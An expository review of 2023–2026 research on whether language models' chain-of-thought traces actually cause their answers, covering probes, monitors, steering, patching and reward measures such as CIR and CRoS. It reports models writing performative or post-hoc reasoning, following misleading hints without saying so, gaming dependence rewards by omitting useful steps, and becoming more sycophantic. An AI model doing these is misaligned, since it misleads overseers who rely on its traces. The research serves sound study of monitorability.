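To argue that a trace that doesn't mention the hint had no effect on the answer, an experimenter would need to replace it with a trace generated without the hint, keep the hint in the prompt, and find that the model still gives the hinted answer. Even then, the hint might have affected the original answer through the trace, with the direct route from hint to answer available only as a backup.

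## Answers that can be read from the model's activations early

Researchers use probes to study when a model's answer becomes fixed, which changing a trace or a prompt does not show. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the final answer from internal activations while the model writes the trace. If the probe succeeds near the start of a trace, the rest of the trace may be a post-hoc justification.

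### Three readings of an unfinished trace

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA. Every question has four options. At many points in each trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

1. *Attention probe.* The probe takes one layer's activations at all the tokens so far, gives some tokens more weight than others, and outputs a probability for each option.
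2. *Forced answer.* The researchers cut the trace and make the model choose an option at once, as in the truncation test of 2023.
3. *Monitor.* Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and names the option it points to, or replies "N/A" if it points to none. Its instructions forbid it to solve the question itself.

The probe has to combine information from many tokens. On R1's MMLU traces, the best attention probe was right 88% of the time on average, while a probe that used one token at a time was right 32% of the time. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28%, about chance, which suggests that the probes were not solving the questions themselves.

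Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the probe and the forced answer predict the final answer much better than the monitor does. In these cases, the model keeps writing as if it were undecided. In one example, R1 had to choose the meaning of "New World Order" from four options. It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe gave option B a probability of over 90% from the first step onward.

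On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning for both models, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

The researchers summarised this as a single rate by measuring how steeply each method's accuracy rises over the trace and averaging the difference between the slopes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% while the monitor's rises from 20% to 90%. Over the whole trace, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.70, so the rate is 0.60.

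| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

By this measure, R1 shows almost no performative reasoning on the harder questions, but GPT-OSS still shows about half as much as it does on the easier ones.

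There can be a gap even when the rate is near zero. If the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout, their slopes would be equal and the rate would be zero. The monitor also lags partly because its instructions tell it to treat a review of the options as neutral and to answer "N/A" rather than guess early. The model could be using the trace to gather facts it needs while the monitor still answers "N/A". The early accuracy of the forced answers on MMLU-Redux is stronger evidence, since it does not depend on the monitor.

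#### Model size and early stopping

Boppana and colleagues also tested four smaller models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU-Redux. The probe for the full R1 was accurate almost immediately, while the probe for the smallest model started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace. The gap between probe and monitor was also smaller for the smaller models, especially early in the trace.

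Results differ clearly between the largest and smallest models, but the trend across the sizes in between is unclear. The 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models gave similar results, and probes at most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model failed, perhaps because their training was unstable.

If an answer is ready early, software can stop the trace as soon as the probe is confident. The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The detailed results for R1 differ somewhat. Stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU-Redux, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond. In both cases, R1 kept 97% of its original performance. Scalena and colleagues used a similar method to shorten traces by up to 55% with negligible loss.

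These savings show that models often do not need the last part of a trace. The part before the stopping point may still have produced the answer.

#### Second thoughts

The monitor also labelled the steps in which a model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered something. If these steps were only for show, they should be just as common when the model is already confident in its answer. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. The labelled steps made up 2.0% of all steps in these traces and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

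These steps were about half as common in the confident traces, so the abstract's statement that they occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in confidence is too strong. This rate suggests that many of the steps reflect real uncertainty but some do not.

It is also unclear whether reconsidering helps to change the answer. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's prediction as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. The results also changed substantially with the number of steps and the size of jump counted.

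### Why a readable answer may not be settled

One of Boppana and colleagues' examples shows that an answer can change after a probe has read it with high confidence. The question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first predicted option B, which follows the rules of Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 wrote about a difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

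A probe that predicts a model's final answer from its early activations can be right nine times out of ten because a model that initially favors an option usually ends up choosing it, even if the reasoning could still have changed its answer.

A probe may also pick up the name a model is about to write instead of its final answer, because the activations just before a name must contain what the model needs to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two signals using artificial reasoning problems with several candidate answers. They picked traces in which the model mentioned a wrong candidate before the right one, and took the activations from just before it mentioned the wrong one. They trained one probe to predict the name about to appear and another to predict the final answer.

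For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing, and the second was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it. A probe could read it 18% of the time sixteen tokens before its first mention in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before. Two tokens after the mention, this had fallen back to 39%.

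This does not overturn the MMLU results. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode on MMLU questions, a probe that used all the text so far detected the final answer much more strongly than the next candidate. They changed the model, task and probe together, so the experiment doesn't show which change reversed the result. R1 was also accurate when forced to answer early on MMLU-Redux, so it could already give the answer that the probe found.

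On other tasks, the model cannot give the answer early in the trace. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that the answer a model gives when asked directly usually becomes correct and stays correct only near the end of the trace. Garcia likewise found little early commitment to an answer on grade-school maths.

A model may settle on an answer early and still take its final answer from the trace, in which case the early answer is only a backup. An experimenter has to change the early answer to learn whether it affects the final one.

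### Steering the answer before the trace begins

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this with five ordinary language models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They used four sets of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence about the past contains something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima (Anachronisms); questions about the order of three things, given clues (Logical Deduction); whether an action is acceptable (Social Chemistry); and whether a sentence about sport is plausible (Sports Understanding).

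Their probe is a single direction in the model's activations. For 500 questions, they recorded the activations at the last token before the trace, which is the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They then subtracted the average for questions that the model went on to answer "no" from the average for those it answered "yes":

w = mean(yes) − mean(no)

To predict the answer to a new question, they measured how closely its activations pointed along w. To steer the answer, they added a multiple of w to the activations at every token the model wrote:

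new activations = old activations + α × w

A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". As a control, they pushed equally far in random directions at right angles to w.

The researchers also took traces that had led to correct answers and replaced them with dots or with a misleading trace that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B. The probe's score, AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

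| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Probe score | Changed by dots | Changed by misleading trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Social Chemistry | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sports Understanding | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logical Deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

On the first two tasks, the trace barely affected accuracy, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly, and dots rarely changed that answer. We would expect these results if the model had its answer before it wrote anything. But a misleading trace changed 70% of the answers on Anachronisms, so the early answer could still change.

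The Sports Understanding results show the risk of relying on the probe alone. Before the trace began, the probe predicted the final answer well, yet replacing the trace with dots changed half of the answers. The activations contained the information, but the model often could not turn it into an answer without writing a trace, at least in that format.

#### What steering changed

Steering along w changed more answers than the random pushes did, and the difference was largest in the two biggest models. At high strengths, though, the random pushes changed about half of the answers, as one would expect if a strong enough push reduces a model to guessing between two options.

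Cox and colleagues then had GPT-5-mini classify the traces in which steering had produced a wrong answer. In *confabulation*, the model states something false that supports the new answer. In one steered trace, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In *non-entailment*, the statements are true but the answer does not follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged it implausible that limes were the cheapest. Cox and colleagues call a trace with both faults a *hallucination*. A random sample of 200 classified traces contained 47 confabulations, 40 non-entailments and 108 hallucinations. The classifier wrongly labelled the other five as sound.

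Cox and colleagues take the confabulations as evidence that steering changes the model's belief about the answer but leaves its ability to reason intact. Hallucinations count against this, since they made up more than half of the sampled traces and were incoherent as well as false.

Confabulation also does not show that the trace had no effect on the answer. Steering may have led the model to write a false premise, and that premise may have led it to the answer, much as a hint can affect the answer through the trace without being mentioned there. Non-entailment is better evidence that steering bypassed the trace, because the trace does not support the changed answer. But Cox and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote the answer, and they acknowledge that this may have affected the answer tokens directly. Turning steering off just before the final answer would separate that direct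 effect from any effect steering had while the model wrote the trace.

#### Steering reasoning models

Cox and colleagues tried the method on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, and it had almost no effect. The model's probe scored above 0.9 only on Anachronisms, and even there steering changed only slightly more answers than random pushes did. They suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they write.

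The model's design could also explain the result. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their own steering experiments because they thought such a design needed a different technique.

They did steer two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, in deciding whether to call an external tool, such as a function that sets a speaker's volume. Before the trace began, probes predicted this choice with scores above 0.9. At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the question set and the direction. Steering derived from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

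In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available changed the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. When steered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

On one set of questions, the strongest steering towards using a tool changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning on and 29% with reasoning off. If the trace had no effect on the decision, turning reasoning on should not have made a difference. Part of the steering's effect therefore probably came through the trace, although longer outputs also gave the researchers more tokens to steer.

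These results do not conflict with the failure on GPT-OSS 20B. A model can often judge with little reasoning whether a tool fits a request, and it may favor an answer before it writes anything. It is less likely to have the result of a calculation by then.

### Sums that models solve while writing

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) looked for early answers to problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ?" The model writes that C is 3, then that B is 5, then that A is 6. The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable at every layer and token position, using 10,000 problems, and tested the probes on 2,000 others. The table shows the best accuracy any probe reached on this type of problem in Qwen2.5-7B.

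| Variable | Calculations needed | Before the trace | During the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| A (the answer) | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

While processing the question, the model had made some progress on the first calculation but almost none on the last. Nine models gave similar results on problems with two calculations. The best probes could read the final answer 18% to 26% of the time before the trace began, and at least 93% of the time during it. The values usually became readable a few tokens before the model wrote them.

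When Llama 3.2 3B wrote a wrong value, a probe had often found the right one in the model's activations at an earlier step.

Kudo and colleagues used *activation patching* to test what the answer depended on. Like Brauer and colleagues in their filler experiment, they copied activations from one problem into another and checked whether this made the model give the first problem's answer.

Patching the trace often had this effect, especially in the most recent equations, but patching the question had little effect. Because the researchers kept the words of the trace fixed, patching the question tested the direct route from question to answer, and they found little sign of that route.

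Kudo and colleagues note that their results are compatible with an earlier version of Cox's results. Models can answer many questions about sport or anachronisms from knowledge they already have, and Cox's probes did worst on Logical Deduction, where models have to work out the answer. The arithmetic results also depend on the models, which have 3 to 34 billion parameters and date from 2024. Greenblatt's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 showed that more capable models can do short sums like these without writing out any steps, so their answers might be readable much earlier.

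### When the method of patching changes the verdict

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, used patching to argue that models often bypass their traces. They replaced the activations at the trace's tokens with activations from a prompt without a trace, and measured how much the log-probability of a fixed answer fell. As a control, they patched the same number of tokens elsewhere in the prompt. Their measure of the trace's influence is

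CMI = max(0, D − K) / (D + K)

where D is the fall from patching the trace and K is the fall from the control. If D is 3 and K is 1, CMI is 0.5. A score of 0 means a complete bypass, in their terms.

They applied this to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with eight prompts:

| Type of question | CMI |
|---|---|
| Factual | 0, 0 |
| Arithmetic | 0, 0.08, 0.13 |
| Logic | 0, 0.37, 0.56 |

On ten further factual questions, where they replaced the activations with noise, CMI was never above 0.01.

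The pattern is plausible, but this pilot is weak evidence for it. The researchers wrote the traces and answers themselves. The highest score comes from a trace containing the false conclusion that Bob is the oldest because he is between Alice and Carol. The published prompts already include the final answer. Even with the trace intact, the model gave every reference answer a probability below 1 in 100,000, so the experiment reveals little about how the model reaches answers it would actually give.

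CMI can also be zero when patching the trace has an effect. For example, if D is 3 and K is 4, CMI is 0 because the control has a larger effect.

#### Adding three-digit numbers

A study from Brown University found that the same step can look idle or load-bearing depending on how researchers patch it. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers. They put 256 traces into a standard format, like this one for 111 + 435:

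111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

They then changed one number and checked whether the model's next result changed to match. For example, if the second 511 becomes 611, the model should write 641 instead of 541. Across five steps, the model followed the change 39.3% of the time on average.

When Kang and colleagues changed the total at the end of the working, the model repeated the altered total only about half the time and otherwise gave the original. They infer that in at least half of the cases, the model had reached its answer independently of the trace. That does not follow, because the trace still contained 541 + 5, so the model could have recalculated the total.

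Their more detailed tests concern the step that produces 541. In some, they also controlled the model's *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier tokens.

| Number changed | Attention | Model followed the change |
|---|---|---|
| First 511 | Free to adjust | 9.4% |
| Second 511 | Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Both | Free to adjust | 100% |
| Second 511 | Fixed as in altered traces | 14.7% |
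| Second 511 | Fixed as in normal traces | 73.3% |

Changing either copy of 511 alone had little effect, but changing both always changed the result. This is redundant causation within the trace.

The last two rows suggest that a single edit has so little effect because the model shifts its attention away from a number that conflicts with the rest of the trace. Kang and colleagues prevented this shift by imposing attention patterns from unaltered traces of other sums, and the model then followed the altered number in most cases. Fixing attention is an unusual intervention, but it cannot alone explain why the model followed the altered number more often, because patterns from altered traces did not have the same effect.

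This comes close to Lewis's suggestion of comparing a process with one that has no backup. The normal attention patterns show where the model gets its information when nothing is wrong, and keeping them fixed stops the model from switching to other sources. On that evidence, the model usually calculates 541 from the 511 just before it.

The model mostly followed the change when the researchers made it in layers 5 to 19, but kept the original result when they made it in earlier or later layers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers check the trace for inconsistencies, so a change made after them goes undetected, while a change in the last layers comes too late to affect the calculation.

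When the model could continue after an error, it explicitly corrected the error in about two-thirds of 3,072 traces. In another 16%, it added a step that compensated for the error without mentioning it, which Kang and colleagues interpret as justifying an answer it had already computed. In one such trace, the researchers changed 252 + 175 to 252 + 500, and the model continued with "− 325". Since 500 − 325 is 175, the number in the question, the model could write this step without first computing the total, 427.

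## Dependence on the trace before and after reinforcement learning

Most of the models in these experiments had already finished training. To learn whether reinforcement learning makes a model rely on its trace, researchers have to test the same model before and after that training. There are good reasons to expect either result.

In GRPO, a common method of outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question. Training then makes the responses that score above the group's average, and their traces, more likely. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a puzzle. Four work through it line by line, and three of these are right. The other four contain only a vague plan, and one is right. The average score is 0.5, but the line-by-line responses average 0.75, so training makes such traces more common.

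If two of the four responses are right in each group, detailed traces have no advantage, and training doesn't encourage them. Training still strengthens whatever led to the right answers, which may be the model's ability to answer straight from the question. As that ability improves, a trace that helped at first can become unnecessary.

### Earlier training methods

Before this kind of training became common, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, compared three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The base version had only learned to predict text. The second had also learned to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning). The third had gone through a further stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones.

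On six arithmetic and logic tasks, the researchers kept the question fixed and replaced the trace with either a correct worked solution or a corrupted copy of the model's own trace. They then kept the trace fixed and reworded the instructions or added a misleading suggestion. The table shows the average change in accuracy from each type of replacement, ignoring its sign.

| Version | Effect of trace | Effect of instructions | Accuracy |
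|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.204 | 0.111 | 31.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.179 | 0.156 | 30.0% |
| DPO | 0.138 | 0.066 | 27.5% |

Each stage weakened the effect of the trace. Lower accuracy probably does not explain this. On the four tasks that came with correct solutions, a perfect solution can raise accuracy to at most 1 and a corrupted trace can lower it to no less than 0, so the average of the two changes can reach 0.5 whatever the model's initial accuracy. The effect fell from 0.164 to 0.026 on multiplication but only from 0.496 to 0.417 on GSM8K.

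Bao and colleagues also sorted 24 combinations of model and task by which effects on the answer were statistically significant. Only the trace had a significant effect in four combinations, only the instructions in five, both in ten, and neither in five. In an extreme case, when GPT-3.5 added large numbers, changing the numbers in the trace lowered accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, but a misleading suggestion in the prompt lowered it to 22.8%.

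The Mistral comparison shows that training a model to be a better assistant can weaken its dependence on its traces. However, it covers only one family of models, and neither training stage specifically rewarded correct answers, so it doesn't show how such a reward would affect that dependence.

### Two measures of a trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. These models could follow instructions but had not been trained to write a separate block of reasoning before answering. The researchers chose 40 of the more than 100 tasks in ReasoningGym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers, looking for tasks that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model sometimes got right. For each task,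 they trained on 20,000 examples, with traces of up to 1,024 tokens.

Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is a finer version of the truncation test. They cut the trace after each token and force an answer. If p_k is the probability of the model's actual final answer after k tokens, and the whole trace has T tokens, then

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed from k = 1 to T

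JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. For a choice between "this answer" and "any other answer", it is

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Base-2 logarithms are an assumption here, and they make 1 the highest possible value of JS.

Take an invented four-token trace for the 5-12-13 triangle, "Side 13 total 30":

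| Trace so far | Probability of answering 30 | JS |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.10 | 0.531 |
| Side 13 | 0.50 | 0.147 |
| Side 13 total | 0.50 | 0.147 |
| Side 13 total 30 | 0.90 | 0 |

CIR = (0.531 + 0.147 + 0.147 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.21

If the probability had been 0.90 from the first token, CIR would be 0. If it had stayed at 0.10 until the last token, CIR would be about 0.40. The score therefore depends on how late the answer becomes available, and a trace that presents useful information late can score higher than one that presents it early. This matters mainly when researchers reward CIR rather than only measure it.

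The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), measures whether someone else could follow the trace. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Despite its name, SR is closest to Jia and colleagues' completeness condition, because it tests whether the question adds anything to the trace. A clear derivation that the model ignored would have a high SR and a low CIR.

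### What training changed

In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17. Training the model for accuracy therefore made its traces less important about as often as more important. Tasks that started with a low CIR tended to end with a low one, though the correlation was moderate (0.40).

Some traces almost disappeared. In Futoshiki, the solver fills a grid with numbers that satisfy greater-than and less-than signs. By the end of training, Qwen's trace for one puzzle was a single sentence stating that the player needs to solve it. Llama's was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt. On a geometry task, by contrast, Qwen's traces came to include slopes, equations for lines and the point where they meet, and CIR rose.

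Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy grew by more than 50 points. Smaller gains often came with worse traces. Across all 40 tasks, improvements in accuracy correlated with changes in SR (0.57) but not significantly with changes in CIR (0.17).

The 50-point threshold is specific to these puzzles. When Yu and colleagues repeated the training on the hardest level of the MATH dataset, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The model seems to have needed to write better reasoning to solve more of these problems.

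Training did not guarantee useful traces in the other models either. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored low on both measures on most tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with a higher SR on more tasks, but its CIR was still close to zero on some. On five tasks, a variant of GRPO produced traces much like those from the standard method.

Yu and colleagues infer from a CIR near zero that the model had effectively decided on its answer before it started the trace. The measure supports a weaker conclusion, that the model could have given the answer without the rest of the trace. A detailed trace with a low CIR might still have caused the answer, even though the model didn't need it. But a trace that is only "reasoning process here" contains no reasoning that could have produced the answer.

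#### Training without a trace

To test whether the models needed to reason in writing to learn these tasks, the researchers repeated the training with a prompt that made the models answer immediately and kept everything else the same.

On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason finished an average of 5.3 points behind the one trained to answer directly. It finished 18 points ahead on tasks where at least one of the measures ended high.

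This control doesn't involve cutting or editing a trace, so it avoids the usual worries about unnatural text. It shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve these puzzles without written reasoning. Some of the puzzles, such as rotating a small grid of numbers, may be simple enough to solve in a single forward pass. Because the control uses a separately trained copy, it can't show by itself that the copy trained to reason reached its answers without relying on its trace. Together with that copy's low CIR, though, the control makes this the most likely explanation.

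### Better traces to begin with

A model may also end up with an idle trace because it never writes a useful one, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. To test this explanation, Yu and colleagues collected worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini for eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the Qwen model to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, but not the final answers. The table shows approximate scores at the end of the reinforcement learning.

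| Example traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger numbers of examples. Good written reasoning could therefore help on these tasks, but the model had learned to answer directly because its own traces were poor. So a low CIR after training doesn't show that a trace can't help on a task.

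In Bao and colleagues' comparison, supervised training weakened the trace's effect. The results probably differ because Mistral learned from general assistant responses, while Qwen learned from detailed solutions to the puzzles used in the next stage of its training.

### Rewarding dependence

Yu and colleagues also tried adding one of their measures to the reward, with no example traces:

reward = score for the answer + β × CIR

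They used the same formula for SR. A weight of 1 worked best for each measure. To save compute, they calculated CIR at ten points in the trace instead of at every token. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. On tasks the model could hardly solve, the extra reward did not reliably improve accuracy.

A model could earn the SR reward by copying the question into its trace, but a stricter version of SR, calculated after removing any paraphrase of the question, also rose.

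A higher CIR did not always mean sensible reasoning. One task asks how many swaps would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. In a published example, the model trained on CIR wrote two long lists of numbers between 115 and 992, wrote that it could use the second list to find the minimum, and answered 557, which is in neither list. The answer may well depend on this text, but it does not follow from it. The case resembles Davidson's climber, whose reasons cause his action in the wrong way.

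#### How models can exploit the measures

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, found more systematic problems when they used dependence measures as rewards. They trained Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, on two types of puzzle and tested it on five others. In the training puzzles, the model either answered questions about relationships between siblings, friends and colleagues or completed a grid of numbers with given row and column sums.

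Models that earned extra reward for a high CIR wrote traces averaging 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 for models rewarded only for correct answers. In their traces, 31% of the steps were informative, compared with 52%. A reward based on the 2023 truncation test had similar effects. The researchers suggest that a model can score well on such tests by leaving useful information out of its trace, because the answers it must give when the trace is cut then become guesses that change from one cut to the next.

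In the earlier experiments, which did not reward CIR, traces with a higher CIR tended to be longer, with a correlation of 0.7 for the smallest Qwen model. Rewarding CIR in Gemma instead made traces much shorter. A measure can stop being informative about a model's traces once the model has learned to maximise it.

Rewarding sensitivity to planted mistakes caused a different problem, because the easiest way to let a mistake change the answer is to stop correcting mistakes. The share of traces with signs of self-correction, such as "wait" or "actually", fell to 12%, compared with 18% when only correct answers were rewarded. On a number puzzle called Countdown, the share of steps in which the model tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Causal Consistency Regularization*, likewise penalise a model if its answer stays the same after they swap an operator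 in the trace. Reasoning models can recover from errors when experimenters edit their traces, and this penalty could discourage that.

#### Scrambled traces

To avoid adding or removing information, Yu, Chen and colleagues shuffle the lines of the trace instead. Their score, which they call CRoS, is

F = ℓ(original trace) − average of ℓ(shuffled traces)

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the final answer, given the question and that trace. If ℓ is −0.1 for the original trace and −0.6 and −0.8 for two shuffled versions, to use invented figures, F is −0.1 − (−0.7) = 0.6. The answer was much more likely with the lines in their original order.

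Each trace is shuffled twice, and orders too close to the original are rejected. The score affects the reward only for correct responses. A correct answer earns 1 point, and among the correct responses to a question, the one with the highest score gains another 0.3 and the one with the lowest loses 0.3.

The hint column in the table shows how often the trace acknowledged a misleading hint that had changed the answer. Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with such hints.

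| Training | Accuracy on unseen puzzles | Hint acknowledged | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 20.2% | 0.106 |
| Correct answers only | 41.8% | 18.8% | 0.139 |
| With truncation reward | 34.2% | 4.8% | 0.154 |
| With CIR reward | 34.2% | 10.7% | 0.191 |
| With planted-mistake reward | 43.0% | 16.1% | 0.159 |
| With SR reward | 43.8% | 13.3% | 0.106 |
| With CRoS reward | 46.8% | 34.0% | 0.218 |

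The two papers' results on CIR conflict less than they appear to in this table. On new examples of the puzzles it had trained on, the CIR model scored 32.5%, close to the 34.5% scored by the model rewarded only for correct answers. Its large drop in accuracy was on unfamiliar types of puzzle, and that drop depended on the training data. A CIR model trained only on the number grids scored 43.4% on the unseen puzzles, compared with 39.2% when only correct answers were rewarded.

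The accuracy lead of CRoS also shrinks when it is measured on more problems. It was five points on the 500 problems used for the table, but just over one point on 2,500 problems, where CRoS scored 44.9% and training on correct answers alone scored 43.6%. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, CRoS averaged 53.6% across five levels of difficulty, compared with 50.6% for training on correct answers alone.

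The increase in acknowledged hints is larger, and it persists under a stricter rule that requires the trace to name the hint's source. One question asked for the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips, and the prompt's metadata included a false answer, 0.24609375. The model trained with CRoS correctly calculated 0.234375, wrote that the metadata suggested another answer, and recalculated "to match the expected answer". It then gave the false answer, which did not follow from its arithmetic even though the trace acknowledged the hint.

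The same model followed hints more often after training. If the sycophancy score is the share of questions on which a model adopts the hinted answer, a rough calculation suggests that the model did so without mentioning the hint on about 8% of questions before training and about 14% after. The model also became less likely to decline questions that have no answer, with its refusal rate on one test falling from 11.3% to 4.0%. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its trace is more likely to carry over whatever it wrote there, including an answer to a question it should have refused.

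#### Whether a higher score means reasoning from the trace

CRoS has a weakness as a measure of dependence, because a frozen copy of the model from before training calculates the score. The reward therefore favours traces whose order affects the original model. The trained model may be sensitive to order in the same way, but the score does not test this.

A trace can also matter in ways that don't depend on its order. When other researchers shuffled the lines of finished traces from reasoning models, accuracy barely changed, but the models may still have needed to write those lines in order. Such a trace would get a low CRoS score even if the model could not have reached its answer without it.

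Yu, Chen and colleagues argue that their score, CRoS, responds less to superficial changes than other scores do. When they inserted a sentence revealing the answer and varied its position in the trace, the truncation score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, the planted-mistake score from 0.36 to 0.54, and CRoS from 0.07 to 0.12. But the scores have different scales, and the highest CRoS value is 1.7 times the lowest, compared with 1.5 times for the planted-mistake score, so CRoS is not clearly steadier than the planted-mistake score.

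Other training objectives also don't guarantee that the answer depends on the trace. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe rewarding traces that are informative about the model's output, and report that this makes the trace more relevant to the final answer. Informativeness alone can't establish that, however, because a justification written after the answer is settled can also be highly informative about it. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues penalised reasoning that looked unfaithful and found that this did not guarantee that answers relied on the trace, although their causal tests used a very small model.

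Training on a dependence measure can make an answer depend on the trace. If a model leaves everything useful to the last line of the trace, its answer depends on that line. But the measure does not show whether the answer depends on the argument or on some other feature of the text. A more convincing test would train the model on one measure and then evaluate it with another that works differently. For example, researchers could train with CRoS and then change a number in the trace to see whether the answer changes as the arithmetic implies.

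### Hiding the question

Another approach is to prevent the model from bypassing its written steps. *Causal Chain of Thought* (Gjoreski, 2026) does this without further training. Its method, CausalCoT, breaks a problem into small sub-questions and records which of them depend on which. The model then answers each sub-question in a separate context that contains only the results that sub-question directly depends on.

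In the triangle problem, one sub-question might be to find the third side, given legs of 5 and 12, and the next to find the sum of 5, 12 and 13. Since the second sub-question doesn't mention a triangle, the model can't detect whether an experimenter has replaced the 13 with a wrong value. If the 13 is changed to 14, the answer should become 31.

Across several sets of reasoning problems, CausalCoT made answers more sensitive to changes in the intermediate steps than the strongest alternative did. The difference averaged 12 percentage points and reached 21, and accuracy stayed competitive. Answering subquestions in separate contexts had a similar benefit in the 2023 work on question decomposition, but it reduced accuracy somewhat.

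*CASE* (2026) describes a less drastic method, which prevents the answer tokens from attending to the question. This blocks only the most direct route from the question to the answer. The trace tokens can still attend to the question, and the internal states computed at those tokens remain available when the model answers. Those states could carry a result that the text of the trace does not express, much as the states at filler tokens carried intermediate values in Brauer and colleagues' experiments. CausalCoT avoids this by starting each sub-question in a fresh context.

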